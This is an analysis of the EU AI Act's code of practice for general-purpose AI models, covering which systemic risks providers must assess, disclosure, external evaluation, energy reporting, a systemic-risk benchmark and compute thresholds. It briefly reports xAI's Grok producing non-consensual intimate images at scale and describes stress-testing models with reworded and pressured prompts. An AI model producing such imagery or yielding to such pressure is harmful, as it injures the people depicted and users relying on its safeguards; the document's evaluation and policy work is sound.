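5. The code would be a poor basis for a future technical standard, because it mentioned fundamental rights only as information.
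6. The EU would depart from an international consensus. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 treats biased outputs, privacy violations and abusive sexual imagery as well-established harms of general-purpose AI.

The groups then answered three arguments for the draft. The first was that the code should build on companies' existing safety frameworks to make compliance easy. The groups replied that only one of the frameworks cited in the chairs' explainer made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse content. The second was that risks to rights arise in finished products. The groups replied that these risks also arise from how a company trains and fine-tunes a model, and that the Act gives model providers their own duties regardless of what others must do. The third was the chairs' reading of Article 3(65), and the groups relied largely on the negotiators' letter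 to answer it.

They also said that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". That may be true, but the legal argument needs an answer either way.

### What the Act's wording supports

The negotiators are right that Articles 51 and 55 of the Act address separate questions, but the chairs' condition still applies. Article 55 refers to "systemic risks", which Article 3(65) defines, and that definition begins with the words about high-impact capabilities. The negotiators quoted the part that mentions fundamental rights and left out the beginning. The comparison with the DSA has the same weakness, because the DSA contains no such condition.

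Recital 110 offers more support for the rights groups' position. It lists examples of systemic risks, including negative effects on democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". It also mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the dangers that international approaches have identified. The legislators are therefore unlikely to have thought that discrimination fell entirely outside the concept of systemic risk. However, a recital can only help to interpret an article, so any condition set in the article still applies.

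Article 51(1)(b) creates a difficulty for the chairs' reading. The provision lets the Commission place a model in the class because the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. If the Commission did this to a model with modest abilities and very wide use, the chairs' reading might leave its provider with no systemic risks to assess, since none of the model's risks would be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Legislators do not usually create a power that would have so little effect. One answer is that such a model should not be in the class, because it poses no systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines the term.

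The dispute therefore comes down to how strictly one reads "specific". Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, a paper for a June 2026 conference on algorithmic fairness, work through three possible meanings:

- **The whole category of risk occurs only in the most advanced models.** This would exclude discrimination. It would also threaten the chairs' own list, because older models can already help with cyberattacks and disinformation.
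- **The level of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models.** A weak model might give a would-be bioterrorist a little help and a strong one a great deal, and the increase makes the risk systemic.
- **The risk comes from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if others share them.** Writing text would count, so almost every harm from a language model could qualify.

The three legal and AI ethics scholars would prefer the broadest meaning but conclude that the middle one fits the Act best. The middle meaning matches the Act's definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity, and recital 110 says systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities. The Commission's guidelines also treat high-impact capabilities as more than the ordinary generation of text or images.

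If that is correct, the definition alone cannot exclude discrimination. It also matters whether advanced models make discrimination significantly worse, and the evidence on this is mixed. CDT cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. Hacker and colleagues report that implicit bias seems to increase with size in Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models, while training on feedback from people or other AI models can reduce some explicit bias. Companies also use the best models for more tasks and trust them more, so the same rate of bias can harm more people. Most of this research tested models that are now several generations old.

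The answer differs for other harms. For privacy, CDT Europe pointed to research showing that models memorise more of their training data as they get larger, which would make the risk grow too. Abusive sexual imagery is a harder case for the rights groups to argue, because people make "nudified" pictures with image models far behind the frontier. Hacker and colleagues describe how xAI's Grok produced non-consensual intimate images in large numbers on the social network X. Much of that harm came from building the model into a large platform, and a less advanced model could have done similar damage.

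The chairs' second draft is perhaps the best evidence that they had a choice. It included discrimination among the mandatory risks and listed the considerations used to select them, the first of which was that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Three months later, the same chairs removed discrimination under the same definition. They may have come to a better view of the law, but the Act did not force them to drop discrimination, and it probably did not force them to include it either.

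### What the final code requires

The final code did not put discrimination back on the mandatory list, but it changed how companies must look for risks beyond the four on that list. According to *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, signatories must list potential risks of five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. The code's examples range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes.

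The signatory then sorts this list using the code's account of what makes a risk systemic. Hacker and colleagues describe two sets of characteristics. The essential ones repeat the three parts of the definition in Article 3(65), including specificity. The contributing ones include whether the risk grows with the model's reach, develops quickly or is hard to reverse. Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess the four specified risks, regardless of how this sorting turns out.

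The code only partly meets the demands of March 2025. Providers again have to investigate risks instead of choosing from a set of options. Fundamental rights are now part of the starting point for that investigation, which largely meets the complaint that the third draft mentioned them only as information. But the specificity condition still applies, and a provider can use it to remove discrimination from its list of risks. If a provider drops a risk, the code gives outside evaluators and downstream companies no separate way to take it up.

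The groups got part of what they wanted on the shift of responsibility downstream. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they should take account of the software into which others may build their model, where this is reasonably foreseeable. Although the chapter applies only to models, a provider therefore cannot simply ignore what happens in products.

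Two of the chapter's introductory principles could matter in a dispute. Under the first, signatories resolve doubts about the risk lists by considering the probability and severity of harm and the definition in Article 3(65), which raises the argument about "specific" again. Under the second, the precautionary principle, signatories should consider current adoption rates when they identify systemic risks. A rights group could therefore argue that a bias in a very widely used model deserves attention even if smaller models share it.

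The AI Office can also influence whether these risks must be assessed without amending the code. In a note in the second draft, it said that systemic risk must mean the same for all providers, including those that do not sign, and that parts of the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines. The final chapter requires signatories to read it together with any such guidance.

### A discriminatory hiring tool under the two texts

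Suppose a software company builds a tool on top of a systemic-risk model to rank job applicants, and thousands of European employers use it. The model gives lower scores to people whose cover letters show features of a minority dialect. The second draft described a very similar case in its mandatory list, so the model's provider would have had to assess it.

Under the third draft, the provider would have started with the four mandatory risks, none of which fits. It would then have asked whether it could reasonably foresee other systemic risks. It would have found it hard to say no, because the appendices mentioned possible risks to non-discrimination and listed discriminatory bias and the number of business users as possible sources of risk. Finally, it would have asked whether the risk was specific to its model's high-impact capabilities. If it decided that older models had the same bias,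 it could have stopped there.

If the provider had selected the risk, it would have written at least one scenario of how the harm could occur, estimated the level of risk, and compared it with its own criteria for acceptable risk. It would not have needed to define a tier at which bias became unacceptable.

Under the final code, discrimination belongs on the provider's initial list because risks to fundamental rights are one of the five types. The provider then considers the risk's characteristics. The tool's many users and the ease with which a bias in one model spreads to other products both favour treating the risk as systemic. The provider can still decide that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, but it must base that decision on an analysis. If it identifies the risk as systemic, it must analyse it further, decide whether it is acceptable and, if not, reduce it before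 putting the model on the market.

The chairs expected other laws to deal with such a case. For hiring tools, the main one is the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which requires the toolmaker to manage risks and check its data for bias. CDT found gaps in this protection. The toolmaker has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through its system's design or by providing technical information, and it may be unable to correct a bias inside someone else's model. Under the third draft, the model's provider would have documented its bias-detection methods for the AI Office but not for the toolmaker. CDT makes a strong point but somewhat understates what toolmakers can do, since they can test the rankings and choose a different model.

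The other laws on the chairs' list would add little here. The DSA requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines. The Digital Markets Act does not require any assessment of risks to fundamental rights. The GDPR applies to applicants' personal data, but European data protection authorities decide case by case whether it also covers a model itself.

The Omnibus has also weakened the chairs' argument by delaying the high-risk rules for hiring tools until December 2027. Until then, an applicant the tool rejects has to rely on data protection and equality law, and the model's provider has no clear duty under the code to assess the bias.

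Legislators did act on abusive sexual imagery by adding a ban for AI systems through the Omnibus. This fits the chairs' view that product rules are the right place to deal with such harms, but filling that gap required a new law.

### Where safety groups and rights groups differed

The AI safety organisations The Future Society and Pour Demain supported the rights groups on this point by signing *Civil society's urgent warning*. The letter asked the drafters to add risks to the mandatory list and did not ask them to remove any of the four remaining risks, so neither side had to give anything up. Both sides also wanted independent evaluators. CDT praised the third draft for strengthening outside assessment and for making companies say in advance when they would withhold a model.

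They had differed more openly over the first draft. CDT Europe wrote that the draft's list was "overly focused" on severe risks with little evidence behind them. It called loss of control "fuzzily conceptualised" and doubted that current or imminent models added much to the danger of biological or cyber attacks. It regarded bias and abusive images as proven harms that the drafters had put last or left out, and it wanted the list reordered from the least speculative risk to the most speculative. CDT Europe was judging the models of late 2024, and models have become far more capable since.

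The disagreement was partly about money and staff. CDT Europe worried that small companies and open-source projects would spend their limited resources on speculative dangers. Someone who considers a pandemic or a loss of control plausible would reply that a small chance of an enormous harm can justify more effort than a common but limited harm. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, which is consistent with both arguments.

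The groups also had different worries about what providers would do after finding a risk. CDT Europe warned that broad definitions of manipulation or biological risk could lead companies to block legitimate political speech and scientific work. It was itself asking for measures against sexual imagery, but warned that clumsy filters could affect sex education. A rights organisation therefore gains nothing from a longer list of risks if it leads to indiscriminate censorship.

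Some safety advocates were content with the outcome. Two days after publication, the guest commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) welcomed the safety and security chapter as a powerful incentive towards measurably safer practices. The chairs called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. It gave safety groups much of what they had asked for on the four specified risks, while rights groups had no comparable success.

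### What scholars make of "systemic risk"

Academic critics mostly blame the Act for this outcome. The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it describes a breakdown of the whole system, as when one bank's failure brings down others. In finance the risk depends on how the parts of the system are connected, but the AI Act's definition depends on the abilities of a single model.

Hacker and colleagues think this is a mistake. They would judge whether a risk is systemic by how large the harm is, whether it damages groups or institutions as well as individuals, whether it is irreversible, and how far it can cascade. Large-scale discrimination clearly qualifies by these criteria. They believe it also qualifies under the current Act, though they concede that the evidence linking bias to more advanced models is unsettled. They call the absence of fundamental rights from the four specified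 risks a "significant gap", and they doubt that these rights will get much attention in practice under the general duty to consider them.

Their example of hallucination, when a model presents false information as fact, shows how odd the test can be. Better models tend to hallucinate less often, so the problem looks less specific to the frontier as models improve. Yet a false answer from a good model may be more convincing, and many more people may act on it. The standard for high-impact capabilities moves, with the odd result that a model can stop posing "systemic risk" because a rival releases a stronger one, even though nothing about the model or its use has changed.

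They propose that the Act define systemic risk broadly and specify separately which models must comply with Article 55. Lawmakers could still limit the duties to the largest developers, but they would do so openly as a matter of policy. The negotiators said they had already written a similar separation into the law. If scholars who share the negotiators' aims think it requires an amendment, the negotiators' reading of the current text is probably too optimistic.

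Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, is more sceptical of the whole concept. In *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), Carey argues that legislators used the term "systemic risk" because they did not know what general-purpose AI would do. The law then leaves companies to decide much of what the term covers. Carey also describes a gap between the treatment of models and systems. The Act recognises a systemic risk in the model, but the product in which the harm occurs, such as an ordinary chatbot that gives biased advice, may escape serious oversight unless it falls into a listed high-risk category.

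Part of this criticism is true of the final code. The drafters required companies to assess the four specified risks, but each company initially decides whether it must assess risks involving discrimination, privacy and democratic processes.

### What companies' safety frameworks cover

Each signatory with a systemic-risk model must write a safety and security framework, which sets out how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. Several companies had similar documents before the code existed, and these give some idea of what companies do when nobody requires them to consider rights. The civil society letter cited nine, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The groups found that only one dealt meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse content, and noted that Google's and Meta's left out bias and discrimination.

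These voluntary documents were about catastrophic risks. They did not mention bias, but the companies may have dealt with it elsewhere, for example in ordinary product testing. Still, the omission suggests that a code modelled on existing frameworks would reflect the same priorities.

An early template for the new frameworks had the same focus. In August 2025, METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published an example based mainly on the code's final chapter and written from the perspective of an imaginary developer concerned with "potential catastrophic risks". METR did not present it as a full account of what the code requires, and no company has to use it. But a signatory that adopted such a template without additions would skip the code's step of looking for risks to fundamental rights. Signatories have to report to the AI Office on how they carried out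 their assessments, so the office can ask a company why it left out discrimination.

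## What providers must disclose and who can check it

Under the code, the AI Office can see far more information than anyone else. Companies that build on a model get some of it, and the public gets mainly summaries. For example, a provider that leaves discrimination out of its risk assessment may have to justify this to the AI Office, but a rights group may never see the justification. How much outsiders can check depends on what providers publish and when they must let independent experts test a model.

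### Who receives what

| Information | AI Office | Companies building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (all models) | On request | A selection, and more on request | Only if the provider chooses |
| Summary of training content (all models) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety and security framework (systemic-risk models) | In full | No separate right | A summary, under conditions |
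| Model report (systemic-risk models) | In full | No separate right | A summary, under conditions |
| Serious incident reports (systemic-risk models) | Yes | No separate right | No |

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* includes a technical documentation form on which providers record details such as the model's design, training data, computing power and energy use. The form shows who may see each item. A company that builds on the model can also ask for further information it needs, and the provider should normally supply it within 14 days.

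The public has no right to see this documentation. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories were only "encouraged to consider" whether they could publish some or all of it. The final code keeps this provision, so a company can consider publishing, decide against it, and still comply.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out further documentation for systemic-risk models in its safety and security chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The main documents are the company's safety and security framework and the model report, which applies that framework to one model.

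The framework must also say who in the company is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist, distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. The company must also give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Because the analysis is public, outsiders can see what a good framework should contain even where they cannot read a company's own.

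The model report describes the model, the risks the provider assessed, the test results, the safeguards, and why the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable. The provider must give the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 working days if the provider is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. After release, the provider must also report serious incidents. The deadline for a first report ranges from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

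Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their framework and model reports only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary of a model report if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process.

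If a company finds that its new model, without safeguards, would give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the AI Office gets the test results, a description of the safeguards and the company's argument that they are good enough. A software firm that wants to build a laboratory assistant on the model learns the model's capabilities and limits, and which uses the company forbids. Members of the public may learn only that the company tested for biological risks and added protections, which would not be enough for them to judge whether the tests were any good.

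### The July 2025 statement and the case for secrecy

MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025) reported on 7 July, three days before the code was published, that civil society organisations and academics had called for more public transparency. They objected that the final version had limited the public transparency measures, and were especially concerned about the documents in which providers explain their risk management. They evidently knew something of the final text by then, but there was little time left to change it.

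They argued that publishing these documents is fully in line with the Act's provisions and underlying principles, which answers a possible objection that a code cannot add to the law. Publication can help with the assessment and mitigation that Article 55 requires, because outside researchers may notice a missing scenario or a badly designed test. The drafters partly accepted this connection, since Measure 10.2 requires publication where it is necessary to assess or mitigate risk. But the provider is the first to judge whether publication is necessary, and one that trusts its own assessment will rarely decide that it is.

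The Act does not go as far as the coalition wanted, however. It expressly requires providers to publish the training summary but has no similar clause for risk documentation. It is easier to argue that the Act permits wider disclosure than that it requires it. The Act's confidentiality rules oblige authorities to protect the trade secrets they receive, but they do not stop a company from publishing its own report.

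Providers have reasonable grounds for keeping some of this material private. A full model report could show competitors how a company trains and tests its models. A detailed description of a filter could help people get around it, and detailed test results could show attackers which model to use and what to ask it. A company may also describe a weakness more frankly to a regulator if it does not expect the description to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit.

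These are good reasons to remove particular passages, but weaker reasons to publish only a summary. If a company leaves an awkward result out of a summary, readers can't tell that anything is missing, as they could with a redacted report. But a company that had to publish the whole report might write a blander one, and the AI Office would then learn less too.

A dispute about the social network X shows how EU institutions handle similar documents under another law, the Digital Services Act. Very large platforms send the Commission the risk assessments that the act requires. When someone asked for X's 2023 report, the Commission refused to assess whether it could be released. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report* reports that the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, rejected the Commission's general presumption against disclosure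 and found maladministration. She said the Commission had to work out for itself which parts were commercially sensitive.

A journalist could likewise ask the Commission for a model report under the EU's access to documents law. That case would be harder to win, because Anjinho relied on the fact that the Digital Services Act ultimately requires platforms to publish their risk reports, and the AI Act doesn't require providers to publish model reports. But her point that the Commission must decide for itself whether information is commercially sensitive is based on the access law, so it should apply to model reports too.

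### When outsiders must test a model

If the public cannot read the evidence, independent experts can still check some of it. The final code makes external evaluation the default. For each systemic risk that it assesses, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to its own staff, unless one of two exceptions applies:

1. **The model is similarly safe or safer with regard to that risk.** The provider compares it with a reference model that has already been through the process. The new model must not create materially different ways for harm to occur, do better on relevant quick benchmarks, or differ in other ways that could foreseeably raise the risk.
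2. **The provider cannot find a qualified evaluator.** It must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception should rarely cover a company's new flagship model, since companies usually release one because it is more capable than the last. It will matter more for smaller or cheaper versions. The second exception is easier to abuse. Few organisations have both the expertise to test for risks such as biological ones and the security to handle the results, so a provider that offers little time or poor terms may get no suitable applicants. The provider must justify in its model report why it had no evaluator, so the AI Office can challenge a half-hearted search, though probably only after the model is on sale.

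An evaluator counts as qualified if it has the relevant expertise, adequate information security and an agreement to protect confidential information. The provider chooses the evaluator and must give it enough access, information and time. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office has since held on evaluators' qualifications and independence. The AI Office has also sought experts' views on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models, in the Commission's *Call for participants*. The code's general wording evidently left practical questions open. The AI Office also asked about external evaluation in its first formal information requests, in August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

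After release, the code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable versions, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Where appropriate, this includes versions with fewer safeguards, which matter because refusals can hide what a model can do. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow rules on security, user data and responsible disclosure, and can normally delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 working days. This access may be the most useful right in the chapter for academics and civil society groups with technical staff, because they can publish what they find.

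Critics disagreed about whether the third draft weakened or strengthened external evaluation. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), from a human rights group that works on video and AI-generated media, recalls that the group had protested in March against the draft's "retreat from default third‑party evaluation". CDT had praised the same draft for strengthening outside assessment. The draft's wording fits CDT's view better, because it committed signatories to obtain independent external assessments before putting a model on the market, unless the model qualified as sufficiently safe. WITNESS may have been thinking of how many models could skip assessment under that exception.

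The third draft referred to external assessments of systemic risk, which included tests of the model. The final code kept the default but requires only the tests. An outside evaluator can therefore report that a model helps with cyberattacks in a given experiment, but the provider need not seek an outside opinion on whether it chose the right risks, set a sensible limit or drew the right conclusion.

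WITNESS welcomed the code's requirements for independent red-teaming (attempts by outsiders to make a model misbehave) and third-party audits of high-capability models, but in the same article regretted that a "more robust" requirement for third-party evaluation was missing. These views are consistent if the group was relieved that a duty exists but disappointed by the exceptions. WITNESS also overstated one gain when it wrote that providers must produce detailed, publicly accessible documentation of a model's architecture and design choices. The code only encourages them to publish this.

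WITNESS listed other, more solid gains: a more comprehensive approach to systemic risk, attention to democratic integrity and human rights, monitoring after release and mandatory cooperation with the AI Office. It also welcomed commitments on copyright opt-outs and complaint channels for rightsholders. Bruna Martins dos Santos, its policy and advocacy manager, called the final version more balanced than earlier drafts but was still concerned that companies' interests had taken priority over requests to protect fundamental rights.

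### The missing energy figures

A dispute arose over electricity, where the code appears to ask for less than the Act. The Act requires every provider's technical documentation to include the model's known or estimated energy consumption. According to *Energy and resource efficiency*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the Act lets a provider that does not know the consumption base the figure on the computing resources it used.

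The code's documentation form is more lenient. If a provider cannot estimate the energy used in training because it lacks critical information from its compute or hardware supplier, it can leave the figure out and state what kind of information is missing.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislative process, called this a loophole. In July 2025, he asked the Commission to fix it when it assessed whether the code was adequate (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*).

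A rough calculation supports his point. Suppose a company trains a model for 60 days on 10,000 rented chips, each drawing up to 0.7 kilowatts. The chips use at most 10,000 × 0.7 kilowatts × 1,440 hours, or about 10,000 megawatt-hours. If cooling and other equipment add a fifth, the total is about 12,000. The company may not know the exact power draw or the data centre's overhead, so the estimate could be well off. But it knows how many chips it rented and for how long, and the Act separately requires it to document the computing resources and training time, so few providers should lack any basis for an estimate.

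The Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole. Although it had not written the text, this narrow view of its task is hard to defend, because judging whether the code covers the Act's duties seems to require comparing individual duties with individual clauses. The Commission could have approved the code while stating that providers could not rely on it for missing energy data.

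Lagodinsky complained to the Ombudsman in October 2025. He argued that the exemption violates the Act's binding text and makes the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). His first claim is strong, but the second goes a little too far, because following the code does not prove compliance and the AI Office can still ask a provider for an estimate under the Act itself. In practice, though, a company that has filled in the official form correctly will feel entitled to disclose nothing more.

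Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* lists as case 3162/2025/MIK. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she asked the Commission to address the energy complaint and clarify its claim that it could not assess individual elements of the code. She also asked how it would decide whether to give the code general validity, as Lagodinsky had suggested, and requested a first meeting by 20 March.

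The July 2026 amendment to the Act made the question about general validity moot while the inquiry was under way. It also made the question about individual clauses more important for the next version of the code, because the Commission can no longer share responsibility for the verdict with the AI Board.

The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced on 8 October 2026 that the Ombudswoman had closed the inquiry. This encouragement is milder than the finding of maladministration she made over X's report, though she cannot order the Commission to act in either case. Closing the inquiry does not amend the form, so the exemption stays until someone revises the code.

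Lagodinsky's complaint was about the information authorities receive. Providers do not have to publish their energy use, even if they report it in full. *AI, Climate, and Transparency*, a paper on the Act's environmental rules, argues that climate-related disclosures should be public so that customers can compare providers. It also proposes extending the Act to the energy used to run a model for its users and measuring consumption at the server level.

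The Commission has separately commissioned a study of energy use and emissions across a model's life, including development and training, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. The results are meant to support a measurement framework and perhaps a label. A label would tell the public more than the present form does, but providers would need to have the figures that they can now leave blank on the form.

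### What researchers can test from outside

Outsiders do not have to wait for companies to publish, because anyone with ordinary access to a model can ask it dangerous questions and record the answers. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) do this on a larger scale in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. Their Systemic Risk Index, hosted by EuroSafeAI, rates 18 models on the four risks specified in the code of practice, and its source code and data are public.

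The researchers selected 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks. They first gave a model each item as published. These results do not count towards the rating, because the model may have seen public questions in training. The researchers then changed the wording, tone or framing of the request, or asked the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, another AI model embedded the request in a realistic work situation with invented documents, a conversation history and some pressure to complete the task.

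Where a benchmark had a fixed answer or rule, the researchers used it to grade the responses. Otherwise, two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, graded them independently. Scores go up to 100, and higher scores mean safer responses. Dashboard users can choose between an average over all the altered versions and a "worst-case" score, which averages the lowest result for each item.

| Model | Published form | Reworded | Work situations | Average | Worst case |
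|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 93.2 | 89.9 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 79.3 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.4 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.4 | 78.5 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 69.0 | 51.5 | 60.3 | 30.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 16.2 |

Rewording alone changed scores little. The work situations had a larger effect, but its direction varied by model. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 20 points lower than on the published questions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored six points higher. Models also compare differently on average and worst-case scores. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B have almost the same average, but Gemma's worst-case score is more than 14 points higher. Across all 18 models, the worst-case score was 14 to 37 points below the average.

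Part of that drop is arithmetic. A model with a 90% chance of responding safely to each of five independent versions of a request would respond safely to all five only 59% of the time. The worst-case score is still useful because an attacker can also try five times. But a large drop does not by itself show that a model has a particular hidden weakness.

Users can also decide how much a model's general ability should count. If *s* is the safety score, *c* is the model's score on a general capability index and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1, the rating is

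$$\text{score}(w) = s^{1-w}(100-c)^w$$

A model with a safety score of 73 and a capability score of 60 gets 73 when *w* is 0, about 54 when it is 0.5 and 40 when it is 1. The adjustment is meant to reflect that a harmful answer from a more capable model can do more damage. It is crude because the capability index measures general intelligence, not whether a model can help to make a pathogen.

The checks on the method are encouraging but small. The two AI graders scored 0.78 and 0.79 for agreement with human raters, who scored 0.82 with each other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures come from fewer than 100 responses, only five of which concerned loss of control. A human judge found that 83% of 96 sampled rewrites preserved the original harm, but only two-thirds of the manipulation rewrites did, so some manipulation scores may reflect a changed question.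 The graders also come from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the best overall ratings. The human checks make strong favouritism unlikely, but it would have been sensible to add a grader from a third company.

Emmerson and colleagues state that the index does not certify that a model is safe or complies with the law. Users may not understand this. In a survey of 21 volunteers, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not.

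The index also follows the priorities of the code of practice. It has no category for discrimination or privacy, so a rights group cannot use its headline ratings to show that a provider overlooked them. The group could add those tests itself, since the index's source code and data are public, but it would still be testing the finished product from outside, without the model report or a version with fewer safeguards. The researchers also keep harmful answers out of their public dashboard, so they accept at least part of the providers' argument about misuse.

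## How training compute puts a model in the systemic-risk class

Only providers of systemic-risk models have to send the AI Office a model report or bring in outside evaluators. Models enter that class mainly through Article 51(1)(a) of the AI Act, which covers every general-purpose AI model with high-impact capabilities.

Article 51, in the European Commission's online edition, calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" to decide whether a model meets this test. In practice, providers use the much simpler test in Article 51(2). The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP here means the total number of operations, though chipmakers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second.

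The legal test is capability, and compute is only evidence of it, so a provider whose model is above the threshold can try to show that the model is not among the most advanced. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP could also match the best models and so meet Article 51(1)(a), even though the presumption would not apply. But under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider must report a model only if the model crosses the compute threshold or the provider heavily modifies a model already in the class. The Commission would itself have to designate a very capable model trained with less compute.

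### Estimating training compute

For most language models, two numbers give a good estimate. If *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) that the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in its training, then

$$C \approx 6ND$$

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

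Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

This is nearly four times the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, lists the same figure.

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, is much larger on paper, with about a trillion parameters. But it is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token, in this case 32 billion parameters. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

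$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.0 \times 10^{24}$$

So Kimi K2's pre-training used less than a third of the threshold, and about a thirteenth of the compute behind Llama 3.1 405B.

The Commission's guidelines give the formula with the *total* number of parameters only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other designs, the general method is to multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, which for Kimi K2 again means using the 32 billion figure. Using the total by mistake would give 9.3 × 10^25 and put the model far above the threshold.

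The guidelines also seem to contain a technical error. They restrict the formula to models with many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens the model reads at once, a test any modern language model easily passes. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that the guidelines cite instead compares input length with the model's width, which is far smaller than its parameter count. The difference matters when a company trains on very long documents, because the formula then omits a significant part of the computation.

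A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved. One of the guidelines' examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes that training achieves half of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold in just over 23 days. On a page from the drafting period, the European Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold would cost tens of millions of euros.

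### What goes into the total

The formula covers a single training run, but the Act counts *cumulative* compute. Recital 111 includes everything intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". (Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has written.) The European Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It then lists some cases:

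| Activity | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that changes the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public cannot access, including samples later thrown away | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the provider merges into the new one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
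| Training a "parent" model from which the new model learns by distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No |
| Testing and red-teaming | No |
| Research whose only product is what the staff learned | No |

Most of these choices are sensible, but some of the boundaries are hard to apply. A company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100, but if it runs an experiment in generating data and discards everything because the method failed, it counts none of that compute. A company that generates data in many small batches therefore has some freedom to decide whether a discarded batch was a failed experiment or a set of rejected samples.

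The guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning by name, although developers now use it heavily. In this training, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that score well. The general rule seems to cover the compute used for the attempts, since their only purpose is to improve the model.

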